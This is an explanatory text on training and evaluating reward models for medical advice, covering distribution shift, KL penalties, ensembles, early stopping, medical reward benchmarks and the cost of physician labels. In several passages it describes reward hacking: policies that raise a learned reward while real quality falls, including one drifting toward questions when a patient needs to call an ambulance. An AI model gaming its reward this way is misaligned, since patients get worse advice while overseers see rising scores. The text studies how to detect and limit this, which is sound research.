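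Suppose the policy's next question is whether the patient's chest tightness ever comes on at rest, and he answers that it woke him last night. That is a warning sign, and the right reply is to tell him to call an ambulance now. But the reward model was trained on hardly any histories like this one. Because the preferred reply in its training data was usually a question, it may score a question about smoking above the instruction to call. Training would then make the policy reply with another question, and his answer would produce a history even less like the labelled ones.

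Changes in each reply compound over a conversation. If the early policy asked a question in 10% of its replies and the trained policy does so in 80%, the chance that three replies in a row all ask one rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so what Lin and colleagues call response shift in one turn becomes prompt shift in the next.

A KL penalty can miss this if training uses stored histories, because it compares the trained policy's replies with the starting model's on those histories, not on the ones the trained policy would create. Comparing first replies more carefully would not solve the problem either, because the value of a question depends on the patient's answer and on what the policy does with it.

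The consultation is invented, so it shows how the shift can arise but not how often it does harm. General training data may do little to prepare a model for this shift. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes about 800,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, averaging 1.0 rounds of conversation each. The preprint warns that this may limit the model in longer conversations.

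### KL penalties and ensembles

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy stop changing earlier, as ending training sooner would have done. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

A strong penalty also conflicts with the aim of changing the policy a lot. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on the same DeepSeek model, reports a β of only 0.001, compared with 0.04 in the example of the 1,000 replies. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which reset the distance to zero. According to the preprint, the policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. The penalty therefore kept training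 stable but did little to limit total drift.

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models, then uses their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. Suppose four reward models score the pulled-muscle reply at 2, −0.8, −1.1 and −0.9. The average is −0.2 and the lowest score is −1.1, so the policy no longer gains by giving this reply. But if all four learned from the same comparisons that confident replies tend to win, they might all score it near 2, and neither the average nor the lowest score would help.

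Aouad and colleagues list Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) among the work showing that ensembles of reward models can reduce overoptimisation. According to that paper's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In medicine, reward models trained on the same physicians' labels would share any gaps in those labels. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help because several reward models are less likely than one to give all of the policy's answers nearly the same score.

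### Fresh labels

Labelling the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model deals with the shift more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the constants from the earlier table and d = 5, going from one round to four raises the gold score from 1.8 to 4.6. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula is also invalid when the rounds become very short. Fresh labels would not remove the loss from noise, which is part of α.

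The experiment by Razin and colleagues supports labelling the policy's own answers, but it also suggests keeping some other answers, much as *DeepSeekMath* keeps some older data. A reward model trained half on the policy's answers and half on the dataset's was only two points less accurate on the policy's answers than one trained on the policy's answers alone, and almost 13 points more accurate on the dataset's.

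For dialogue, the new labels would also have to cover new conversation histories. If physicians compared only new replies to old patient messages, the reward model would still have little training data on cases like the man whose tightness woke him at night. After each round, physicians would have to read conversations that the latest policy had held, which makes this remedy expensive.

### Stopping early

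DeepSeek's main protection against reward hacking was to use preference rewards only briefly. The second stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues included rewards from preference-trained models only in the last 400. They write that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. The preprint plots an example in which the reward from the helpfulness reward model rose during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

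The researchers trained that reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. Balancing length removes one of the best-known shortcuts a reward model can learn, but it evidently did not make the reward safe to train against for long. The training examples also had a maximum length of 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, while the reward model later scored answers with no such limit, which is another possible source of distribution shift.

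Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because they had seen reward hacking when using them in large-scale training. They based rewards on checkable answers instead. They say reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks like writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

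The second stage still brought large gains on tests of user preference, from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0. These gains may overstate the improvement for users, since language models grade both tests. DeepSeek-V3 had also labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that style of judging.

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model. DeepSeek could use programming problems, which a computer can check. Medical exam questions are just as easy to check, but a policy could keep its exam score while its advice to patients got worse. A medical developer would need physicians to review the policy's conversations at intervals during training, because the reward would keep rising after the advice had started to get worse.

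## How reward models perform on medical answers

PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model with eight billion parameters, scored lower on two medical tests than on a general one. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that it picked the better answer 87.1% of the time on RewardBench, the general test, and 78.5% of the time on the paper's own medical test. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, ACL 2026) reports 59.0% on ProMedical-Bench, a newer medical test. Guessing would score about 50% on each.

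Much of the fall in these figures comes from differences between the tests. Each uses its own questions, answers and labels, and ProMedical-Bench is also scored differently.

Unlike most reward models, PairRM reads two answers together and predicts which is better. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to use on a large scale. Covering every pair in a group of 64 answers takes 2,016 comparisons, while an ordinary reward model needs only 64 scores.

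### Who wrote the answers and who judged them

PairRM's RewardBench score averages four categories: 98.3% on ordinary chat, 65.8% on difficult chat, 89.7% on safety and 94.7% on reasoning. The safety items require little clinical knowledge, because they test whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

For the medical test, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 pairs of answers that language models had written and GPT-4 had scored. Three annotators with at least three years of biomedical research experience then chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers dropped the pairs where the annotators disagreed or both answers were wrong, which left 777. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier than real use, where a reward model has to score disputed cases too. The annotators could read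 GPT-4's explanation before they voted, which may have biased some of their choices towards GPT-4's.

The test contains little about safety. The annotators' instructions were to prefer harmless answers, but with a note that harmlessness was "generally always the case". The questions are also not much like consultations. About half of the collection they came from is multiple-choice questions, a fifth is questions about research papers, and the rest is open-ended instructions and dialogues.

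UltraRM-13B, a general reward model like PairRM, scored higher on the medical test (75.1%) than on RewardBench (67.6%), so PairRM's lower score here does not prove that medicine is harder for reward models.

ProMedical-Bench has 795 questions from public medical datasets. Geng and colleagues at Xunfei Healthcare, a Chinese company, collected answers from Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote criteria for each question, guided by examples that physicians had corrected. Licensed physicians then independently checked the answers against the criteria, taking about half an hour per comparison, and a senior physician settled disagreements.

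The result is 5,505 comparisons, each on a single criterion. Of these, 3,625 concern proficiency, such as accuracy and completeness, 1,650 concern excellence, such as empathy, and only 230 concern safety. PairRM was right on 79.4% of the proficiency comparisons and 81.7% of the excellence ones, close to its score on UltraMedical's test, but on only 60.4% of the safety ones.

### When safety overrides everything else

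To decide which of two answers is better overall, Geng and colleagues compare them in a fixed order:

1. The answer with fewer safety violations wins.
2. If they have equally many, the one with the higher weighted proficiency score wins.
3. If they are still level, the one that meets more excellence criteria wins.

In one case, a man asks about his pregnant wife's screening results. One reply is warm and interprets the results correctly, but claims "15+ years" of experience with such reports. This is a safety violation because a language model is posing as a clinician, so the plainer reply ranks higher. Discriminatory language and disclosing patient data also count as safety violations, so a low safety score does not necessarily mean a reward model favours dangerous advice.

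The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the models. The 95% intervals for safety are simple estimates that treat the 230 comparisons as independent.

| Model | Proficiency | Safety | 95% interval for safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical-RM (based on Qwen3-8B) | 90.3 | 87.4 | 83–92 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 77.4 | 72–83 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2 | 65.7 | 60–72 | 64.8 |
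| Qwen3-8B, without further training | 49.7 | 65.6 | 60–72 | 64.3 |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 79.4 | 60.4 | 54–67 | 59.0 |
| Meditron-70B | 64.9 | 57.2 | 51–64 | 53.4 |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B | 77.2 | 53.0 | 47–59 | 51.1 |

PairRM is probably better than chance on safety, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from barely above chance to about two in three.

The overall score follows the safety score so closely that proficiency hardly affects it. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 91.2% of proficiency comparisons and untrained Qwen3-8B on 49.7%, no better than chance, yet their overall scores differ by only half a point. Qwen3-8B even scored higher overall than PairRM.

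The ranking rule alone does not explain this. The two answers differ on safety in at most 230 of the 795 cases. If Gemini were right on 65.7% of those and 91.2% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 84%, not 64.8%. Perhaps the models see safety differences where the physicians saw none, and these false alarms override sound judgements of proficiency. If so, PairRM's 59.0% reflects its safety judgements more than its grasp of medicine, but Geng and colleagues do not explain the calculation in enough detail to confirm this.

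The wording of the safety criteria may also have lowered some scores. Each criterion describes an error, such as the use of discriminatory language, but the template for comparing two answers asks for the one that better follows the criteria. A model that applied this instruction literally would choose the reply with the error. ProMedical-RM could learn from its training examples that the meaning is reversed, but PairRM, if it received the same wording, could not.

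Two of the specialised medical models, Meditron-70B and medical_o1_verifier_3B, did worse than PairRM. The verifier's 53.0% on safety is consistent with guessing, but the model comes from a project on medical questions with checkable answers, so its developers may not have built it to rank open-ended advice. Meditron-70B is a large language model with extra training on biomedical text. Geng and colleagues take its 53.4% as evidence that size and training on medical text cannot replace structured supervision. That conclusion is too broad, because GPT-5 had the highest proficiency score without any training on ProMedical's data, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. General ability seems to help a lot with accuracy and completeness, and less with safety as this test defines it.

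### What medical training repairs

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraMedRM-8B, on medical comparisons labelled by GPT-4, along with general data on chat, safety and reasoning. It scored 80.5% on their medical test, only about two points more than PairRM.

| Subset | How the answers differ | Pairs | PairRM | UltraMedRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A strong model's answer against a weaker model's | 238 | 95.8 | 94.1 |
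| Hard | Two answers with similar scores from GPT-4 | 196 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| Length | Equal length, but a large gap in score | 180 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| Human | Annotators disagreed with GPT-4's preference | 163 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Average of the four | | | 78.5 | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the length pairs, where a reward model cannot use length as a shortcut. An improvement there would be useful, but it amounts to 12 pairs. Over the whole test, the two reward models differ by 13 or 14 correct answers out of 777, which could easily be due to chance.

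Surprisingly, UltraMedRM got 77.3% of the pairs in the last subset right. It learned its medical preferences from GPT-4, and a perfect copy of GPT-4 would get every pair in that subset wrong. GPT-4's mistakes may have been scattered enough that training on many labels averaged some of them out, though the general data may also have helped.

Medical training made a bigger difference when reward models had to choose the best of several answers to medical multiple-choice questions. The first answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 68.6% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 62.9% when a general reward model chose among several of the model's answers, but rose to 71.4% when UltraMedRM chose. A simple majority vote among the answers did just as well, at 71.5%.

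The general reward model nearly matched UltraMedRM, at 78.3% against 78.7%, when the answers came from a version of Llama-3-8B that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on medical data. How much harm a general reward model does therefore depends on the policy whose answers it scores, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model varies with the starting policy. For a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in the same way, even UltraMedRM was 0.9 points less accurate than the majority vote.

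### Training on one criterion at a time

ProMedical-RM learns from more detailed labels. Geng and colleagues turn each pair into several training examples, one for each criterion on which the answers differ, and the winner can change from one criterion to the next. The reward model reads the criterion along with the conversation and the answer:

P(A preferred to B on criterion c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A on c − score of B on c)))

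This is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra input, and the loss is the usual one, averaged over all pairs and criteria.

Of the two replies to the man whose chest feels tight after he runs, the one with the warnings does better on the criterion "tells him to stop running until a doctor has seen him", while the one with the questions does better on "asks whether the tightness ever comes on at rest". Separate labels record both results, so length or a confident tone is less likely to be mistaken for the real reasons behind a preference.

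To train a policy, Geng and colleagues combine the results into one reward:

reward = proficiency score plus a small bonus for excellence, within limits − penalty × number of safety violations

The penalty for one violation is at least as large as the highest score an answer can get from the other two parts. An otherwise perfect answer with one violation therefore scores zero at most, no higher than a useless but harmless answer.

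ProMedical-RM scored 86.6% overall on ProMedical-Bench, and a version based on Llama-3-8B scored 85.4%, so the result does not depend on one base model. But the test and training data came from the same pipeline, which used the same source datasets, the same filters, and the same language models to write the answers and criteria. Although the test questions were new and physicians judged the answers, the score measures how well the reward model handles new questions similar to those it was trained on. This gave ProMedical-RM an advantage over PairRM, which was not trained on data from this pipeline.

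Geng and colleagues also trained a version of ProMedical-RM that gave each answer a single score without reading any criteria. It was 83.2% accurate, compared with 88.5% for the full model. If these figures are comparable with PairRM's 59.0%, they suggest that most of ProMedical-RM's lead comes from training on the same kind of data, and only about five points from the criteria. Leaving out the safety examples lowered accuracy on safety from 90.3% to 79.2%, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation for their own reward model's decline on safety items.

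These comparisons need caution because the paper is inconsistent. It gives ProMedical-RM's accuracy on safety pairs as 87.4% in the main results, 90.3% in the experiment with missing data, and 77.4% in the text of an appendix. The last figure is GPT-5's score in the main results. An appendix also names GPT-4.1 as the authority on pairwise comparisons, but according to the main text, physicians made the final judgements.

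The evidence that ProMedical-RM improves a policy is equally unclear. According to the abstract, training against it improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety by 21.7%, but in the main results the reward model itself outperforms untrained Qwen3-8B by almost exactly the same amounts. Geng and colleagues also report that the trained policy outperformed policies trained on other signals, both on their own benchmark and on OpenAI's HealthBench.

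### The same idea on another group's test

A fairer comparison uses UltraMedical's test. Geng and colleagues relabelled UltraMedical's training pairs with their own method, ORBIT's method and one called RaR, then trained Qwen3-8B on each set of labels. All three methods have a language model write criteria for each question. In the plain setting, the reward model was given no criteria. In the other two, it was given the criteria either all together or one at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy.

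| Labelling method | Plain | All criteria together | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraMedical labels | 80.5 | – | – |
| RaR | 79.0 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| ORBIT | 80.9 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ProMedical | 81.9 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| ProMedical with medical literature | 81.6 | 83.2 | 84.3 |

The plain scores range from 79.0% to 81.9%. With 777 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of nearly three points either way, so these scores do not show which labels are best.

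Even the comparison with the original labels is uncertain. The 80.5% score given for those labels is identical to UltraMedRM's published result, and Geng and colleagues report the same score when they repeat the experiment with Llama-3-8B. They seem to have copied the published score instead of retraining on the original labels. If so, some of the difference in the Qwen3 table may come from the base model. Changing the base model alone moved RaR's plain score by 1.4 points.

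Using one criterion at a time helped every method, and the methods ranked in the same order with both base models, so the benefit is probably real but modest. The best result, 84.3%, came from letting the model that wrote the criteria consult clinical guidelines and research papers. It is 5.8 points above PairRM's score on this test, whereas on ProMedical-Bench the lead over PairRM was 27.6 points. The tests score answers differently, so the two leads are not directly comparable, but the smaller one is probably a better estimate of the gain a developer could expect on data from other sources. Even that estimate may be too high, because these reward models were trained on UltraMedical's own questions.

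### Images and reasoning steps

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can read images agree with doctors about which of two answers to a question about a medical image is better. Its 1,026 questions cover 13 parts of the body. Three general practitioners compared the answers overall and on accuracy, relevance, completeness, creativity and responsiveness.

Of the 32 models that Ding and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.9%. The five specialised medical models scored between 51.3% and 57.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. Most of the 32 were general language models prompted to act as judges, not trained reward models, and all are now at least a year old. Still, the result suggests that learning to answer medical questions does not prepare a model well to judge answers, and Meditron's score suggests the same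 for text.

Ding and colleagues also tried to train a better judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 difficult image questions with answers from a larger model in the same family, and its agreement with the doctors rose from 52.2% to 57.5%. Direct preference optimisation, with the larger model's answers as the preferred responses and a smaller model's as the rejected ones, reached 54.9% agreement. Neither method brought its agreement close to that of the best general models.

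*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined process reward models, which score each step of an answer's reasoning instead of the whole answer. In one of its examples, the reasoning includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis. A reward based only on the diagnosis would not penalise the invented result.

Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark by having language models insert errors into correct reasoning and 86 physicians review the results. It contains 6,500 questions with nearly 114,000 labelled steps and 14 types of error, such as omitting a safety check or considering too few diagnoses. Physicians who independently labelled the same steps agreed 84.7% of the time. The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they discarded 1,600 cases that failed this vote. The benchmark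 may therefore lack errors that physicians notice but language models miss.

The main measure averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the relevant steps and raises few false alarms. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. A process reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on similar data scored 86.6%. This score measures something different from ProMedical-RM's accuracy, which is also 86.6%.

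That process reward model still missed nearly half of the errors in which the reasoning skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of the missing safety checks. Including examples of missing safety checks in training raised the share of them it caught by 20.2 points. Physicians' corrections to the training data raised the share of wrong steps it caught by 6.55 points and lowered the share of correct chains with false alarms from 5.6% to 2.1%.

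On this benchmark, process reward models trained on mathematics missed most of the clinical errors. The medical model transferred better to mathematics. Without further training, it beat six of nine mathematics-trained models on each of two mainly mathematical benchmarks. The failure in medicine here is more than a side effect of how one test is scored, and training on medical examples corrects much of it. However, the errors are artificial, and the reasoning responds to exam-style questions and case reports, not to patients.

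### The missing conversations

All four medical benchmarks largely leave out live consultations. Ding and colleagues restricted theirs to single-turn exchanges, and Zheng and colleagues drew on question-answering datasets. UltraMedical and ProMedical took some of their questions from online exchanges between doctors and patients, but language models then wrote new answers. None of these tests has a policy model interview a patient over several turns while a reward model scores each reply.

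Accuracy on such pairs is therefore a poor measure of how a reward model handles the shift that builds up during a consultation. A test of medical dialogue would need pairs in which the replies stay nearly the same but new information in the history reverses their ranking. For example, the ranking reverses once the man with the tight chest mentions that it woke him last night.

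## What physician supervision costs

A simple formula gives the cost of having physicians judge consultations like that one:

cost = rounds × [(items kept / share of items kept) × raters per item × hours per rating × hourly rate + adjudication]

An item can be a preference pair, a complete test case or a rubric (a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer). Adjudication is the cost of having a senior physician settle disagreements. Each round is a new set of labels for a policy that has changed since the previous round.

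Suppose a developer wants 1,000 labelled pairs, and a physician who earns $100 an hour needs ten minutes for each. One label per pair would cost about $16,700. But the developer may want three physicians to label each pair and drop the pairs they disagree about. For the UltraMedical test, Zhang and colleagues kept 777 of 1,000 pairs after expert review. At that rate, the developer would have to start with 1,287 pairs to keep 1,000, and the labels would cost about $64,400. Four such rounds during training would cost about $257,000, or 15 times the original estimate, not counting adjudication.

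### Published prices

Few studies report what physicians were paid, and the published rates are for different kinds of work. Geng and colleagues paid physicians $4 for each half-hour ProMedical-Bench item, or about $8 an hour. Two physicians assessed each item, so if both received $4, an item cost at least $8.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 632.2 hours of work at $24 an hour, a total of $15,172.80, for 7,034 preference pairs. This seems to cover three physicians' labels for each pair and a rubric that two physicians had approved, but not the physicians' later work turning the rubrics into general principles.

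*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics for notes that an AI system writes from recordings of appointments. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 80 conversations for Japan from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria. For each conversation, they budgeted 30 minutes for one physician to revise it and 15 minutes each for two others to review it. The physicians received about 860,000 yen in total, or about 11,000 yen per complete test case (roughly $70 at 150 yen to the dollar).

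| Item | Study | Physician time per item | Hourly rate | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair checked against criteria | Geng and colleagues | about 30 minutes per physician | $8 | $4 per payment |
| Preference pair with three labels and a reviewed rubric | Lyu and colleagues | 5.4 minutes in total | $24 | $2.16 |
| Rubric for a clinical note | Shah and colleagues | 17.7 minutes | $100 | $29.50 |
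| Existing test case adapted for Japan | Hisada and colleagues | 60 minutes in total (budgeted) | about 11,000 yen | about 11,000 yen |

The Japanese price covers only revising existing cases. A language model drafted the changes, and the specialists rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

New cases take much more work. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how 141 physicians built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria. A second physician reviewed every case. Experts then graded answers from three language models against all 30 criteria, and the researchers dropped cases on which the models scored above 50%. Each case, including those dropped, needed 90 judgements, which would take 15 minutes even at ten seconds each. Senior clinicians also audited about a fifth of the remaining cases.

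### The price of 50,000 comparisons

ProMedical's training set has about 50,000 examples. The next table shows what physicians would charge to label that many comparisons at the hourly rates above, based on either ClinAlign's or ProMedical's average labelling time.

| Hourly rate | 5.4 minutes per comparison | 30 minutes per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $36,000 | $200,000 |
| $24 | $108,000 | $600,000 |
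| $100 | $449,000 | $2.5 million |

The highest price assumes one physician per comparison and covers 25,000 hours of work, more than 12 years full-time for one person. It is 23 times the $108,000 that the same number of comparisons would cost at ClinAlign's average. The higher hourly rate accounts for a factor of about 4.2 and the longer time per comparison for about 5.6.

Local pay probably explains much of the difference in rates. Geng's and Lyu's teams work for Chinese companies, Xunfei Healthcare and Ant Group, whereas Shah's company, Canvas Medical, is in San Francisco.

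The difference in time comes from how closely the physicians checked the answers. ClinAlign's 5.4 minutes had to cover three labels and an average of 1.34 rounds of rubric revision, with two physicians in each round. If the reported hours include all of this, a physician spent just under a minute on each label or revision, on average. That may be enough time to notice that only one of two replies mentions the danger signs, but it is probably too little to check a drug dose against a guideline.

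Geng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label their training data rather than paying physicians for 50,000 comparisons. Physicians corrected the generated criteria in batches of 500. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label UltraMedical's comparisons, which cost about $20,000. The same money would buy about 9,300 comparisons at ClinAlign's average price, but only 400 if each took half an hour at $100 an hour.

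### What disagreement adds

Lyu and colleagues had three physicians independently choose the better answer in each of their 7,034 pairs. All three agreed on only 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. On average, two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors did on general prompts. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47.

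The physicians matched the pairs' original dataset labels even less often, only 60% to 64% of the time. Those labels came mostly from ordinary users. Free public labels are therefore a poor substitute for physicians' labels, though physicians' labels are noisy too.

The usual remedy for disagreement between physicians is a majority vote. If each pair has one right answer and each physician independently has the same chance of choosing it, that chance would have to be about 82% to produce ClinAlign's rate of unanimous votes. A single label would then be wrong 18% of the time, a majority vote of three 9%, and a majority vote of five about 5%. Collecting three labels instead of one would therefore triple the labelling bill and halve the errors. In practice, physicians probably disagree mostly on close calls, where extra votes help less.

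Dropping the disputed pairs would have left Lyu and colleagues with about 3,900 unanimous pairs and raised the cost of each from $2.16 to $3.91. It would also have removed the close comparisons that a reward model needs to learn.

For training, a developer might do better to label three times as many pairs once each than to label each pair three times. Gao and colleagues found large gains from extra comparisons, and random label noise did not change the growth pattern that Aouad and colleagues measured. More labels would not remove errors that physicians share, such as a preference for a confident tone. It is worth paying for several raters on a test set, because wrong labels there make a good reward model look bad.

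Written criteria do not remove disagreement between physicians. In the Japanese study, two physicians judged whether the same answers met the same criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgements, with a kappa of 0.51, and their scores for an answer differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both had approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, so they rarely objected to the criteria themselves but often disagreed about whether an answer met them.

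Geng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for ProMedical-Bench, where physicians spent half an hour on each item. More time may improve agreement, but the comparison is rough. Their kappa is weighted, so near misses count as partial agreement, and they used different questions and criteria.

Physicians also differ in what they think to include in an answer. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of 30. This may reflect brevity more than error, since few doctors would cover 30 points in a reply. If so, a reward based on the full list would favour answers unlike those physicians write.

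### Rubrics that physicians write once

A developer can keep using a rubric as the policy changes because it can score any later answer to the same case, whereas a preference label only records a choice between two particular answers. The study of clinical notes shows how much work rubrics take at the start and how much they save later.

For each case, a clinician read the patient's history and a transcript of part of an appointment, then compared three to five notes written by different versions of the AI system. The clinician marked the best and worst notes and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. A language model then scored both notes against the rubric three times. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

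The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 or 3,108 passed this test, depending on the count. The final benchmark uses only 1,646, two for each of its 823 cases. Dividing the cost of the 919 hours among those 1,646 gives about $56 per rubric, almost twice the published $29.50.

The rubrics save clinicians time because they can be reused. The researchers used them to give seven versions of the system more than 216,000 scores. At one minute per score, clinicians would have needed another 3,600 hours to do this themselves, about four times as long as they spent on the rubrics.

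OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each case, for about $14 in total, or $0.02 per rubric. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of a clinician's rubric, but o3's rubrics did not have to pass the test with the best and worst notes.

To compare the two kinds of rubric, the researchers used each rubric to rank the same ten notes and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put about three-quarters of the pairs of notes in the same order.

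| Versions of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

On the early versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. On the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with clinicians' about as well as clinicians' did with each other, or slightly better. This was partly because the notes had improved. Their median score rose from 84% to about 95%, which left less difference between them and made them harder to rank.

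Shah and colleagues argue that o3's rubrics also became better at ranking, because their agreement with clinicians' rubrics held steady or rose. But the cost figures include only one o3 rubric per case, so they apparently used the same rubrics throughout. If so, only the notes changed, and the rubrics may just have suited the later notes better.

Canvas Medical makes the system and paid for the study. The criteria mostly concern whether a note faithfully records an appointment, which a language model can check against the transcript. The right advice for a patient isn't written in any transcript, so a two-cent rubric may be worse value for medical dialogue.

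### Paying again in another country

Developers can save money by buying labels where physicians' hourly rates are lowest, but some of those labels will be wrong elsewhere. Hisada and colleagues graded the same Japanese answers against two versions of the criteria, one that they had only translated and one that physicians had adapted for Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed between versions. Regrading criteria whose wording was the same changed 7.3% of verdicts, so noise probably accounts for less than half of the 17.7%.

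One case, from a Brazilian conversation, involved acute chest pain. The translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers from 18 language models gave them. When the criterion instead required Japan's number (119), 48 of the 54 answers met it. A policy trained on the translated version could lose reward for giving a patient in Japan the correct number.

The effect is easy to miss in average scores, which rose by only 0.027 after the adaptation. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. Average scores may be good enough for choosing between models, but training rewards individual answers, so a wrong criterion can do harm even if the average looks right.

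Physicians also have to revisit existing criteria. More than a third of the problems the Japanese team corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark. In one case, separate criteria awarded seven points and deducted ten for the same advice to stop a medication. Other criteria go out of date when guidelines or vaccination programmes change.

### How ClinAlign stretched its physicians' time

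Lyu and colleagues tried to make a small amount of physician time cover many more questions. They started with 103,575 public prompts, each with two answers from language models. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical ones, and the physicians relabelled them.

GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on the two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician marked mistakes and missing points, and another checked the revision. Physicians approved 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. In all, 111 physicians took part.

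Many of the physicians' corrections recurred across questions. To reuse them, the researchers sorted the rubrics by four features of the question: how urgent it was, whether more information could resolve the uncertainty, whether the user had medical training, and what the user wanted. GPT-5.1 summarised similar criteria within each group, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 general principles.

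The man with the tight chest would probably fall into the group where danger cannot be ruled out without more details. Under one principle for that group, a response should say calmly how serious the problem might be, then give ordered steps, including when and where to get care. Without a physician reading his message, GPT-5.1 could turn this principle into a criterion for his case, such as telling him to stop running until a doctor has seen him. The researchers used the principles this way to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions from UltraMedical.

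They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded its answers against the rubrics. The table shows scores on HealthBench, on its difficult 1,000-case subset HealthBench-Hard, and on the safety and ethics questions of another medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
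|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| From the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| From the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.1's drafts produced most of the improvement on HealthBench-Hard. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points there and 4.1 on the full benchmark. Lyu and colleagues say the revisions also made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety and ethics score fell by 3.6 points. They report no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

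These figures do not measure the full value of the physicians' work, because GPT-5.1 had already seen their majority choices when it wrote the drafts. Measuring the value of the relabelling would have required training another model on drafts based on the original users' labels. The experiment also did not test how well a reward model trained on the 7,034 labels would work, because it used a judge with a rubric instead.

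How a developer uses physicians' criteria also matters. In a pilot study, GPT-5.1 wrote 9,000 answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions with access to the physicians' criteria. Fine-tuning the same small model to imitate those answers raised its score on the training questions from 41.3% to about 52%, but did not lastingly improve its score on 2,000 held-out questions.

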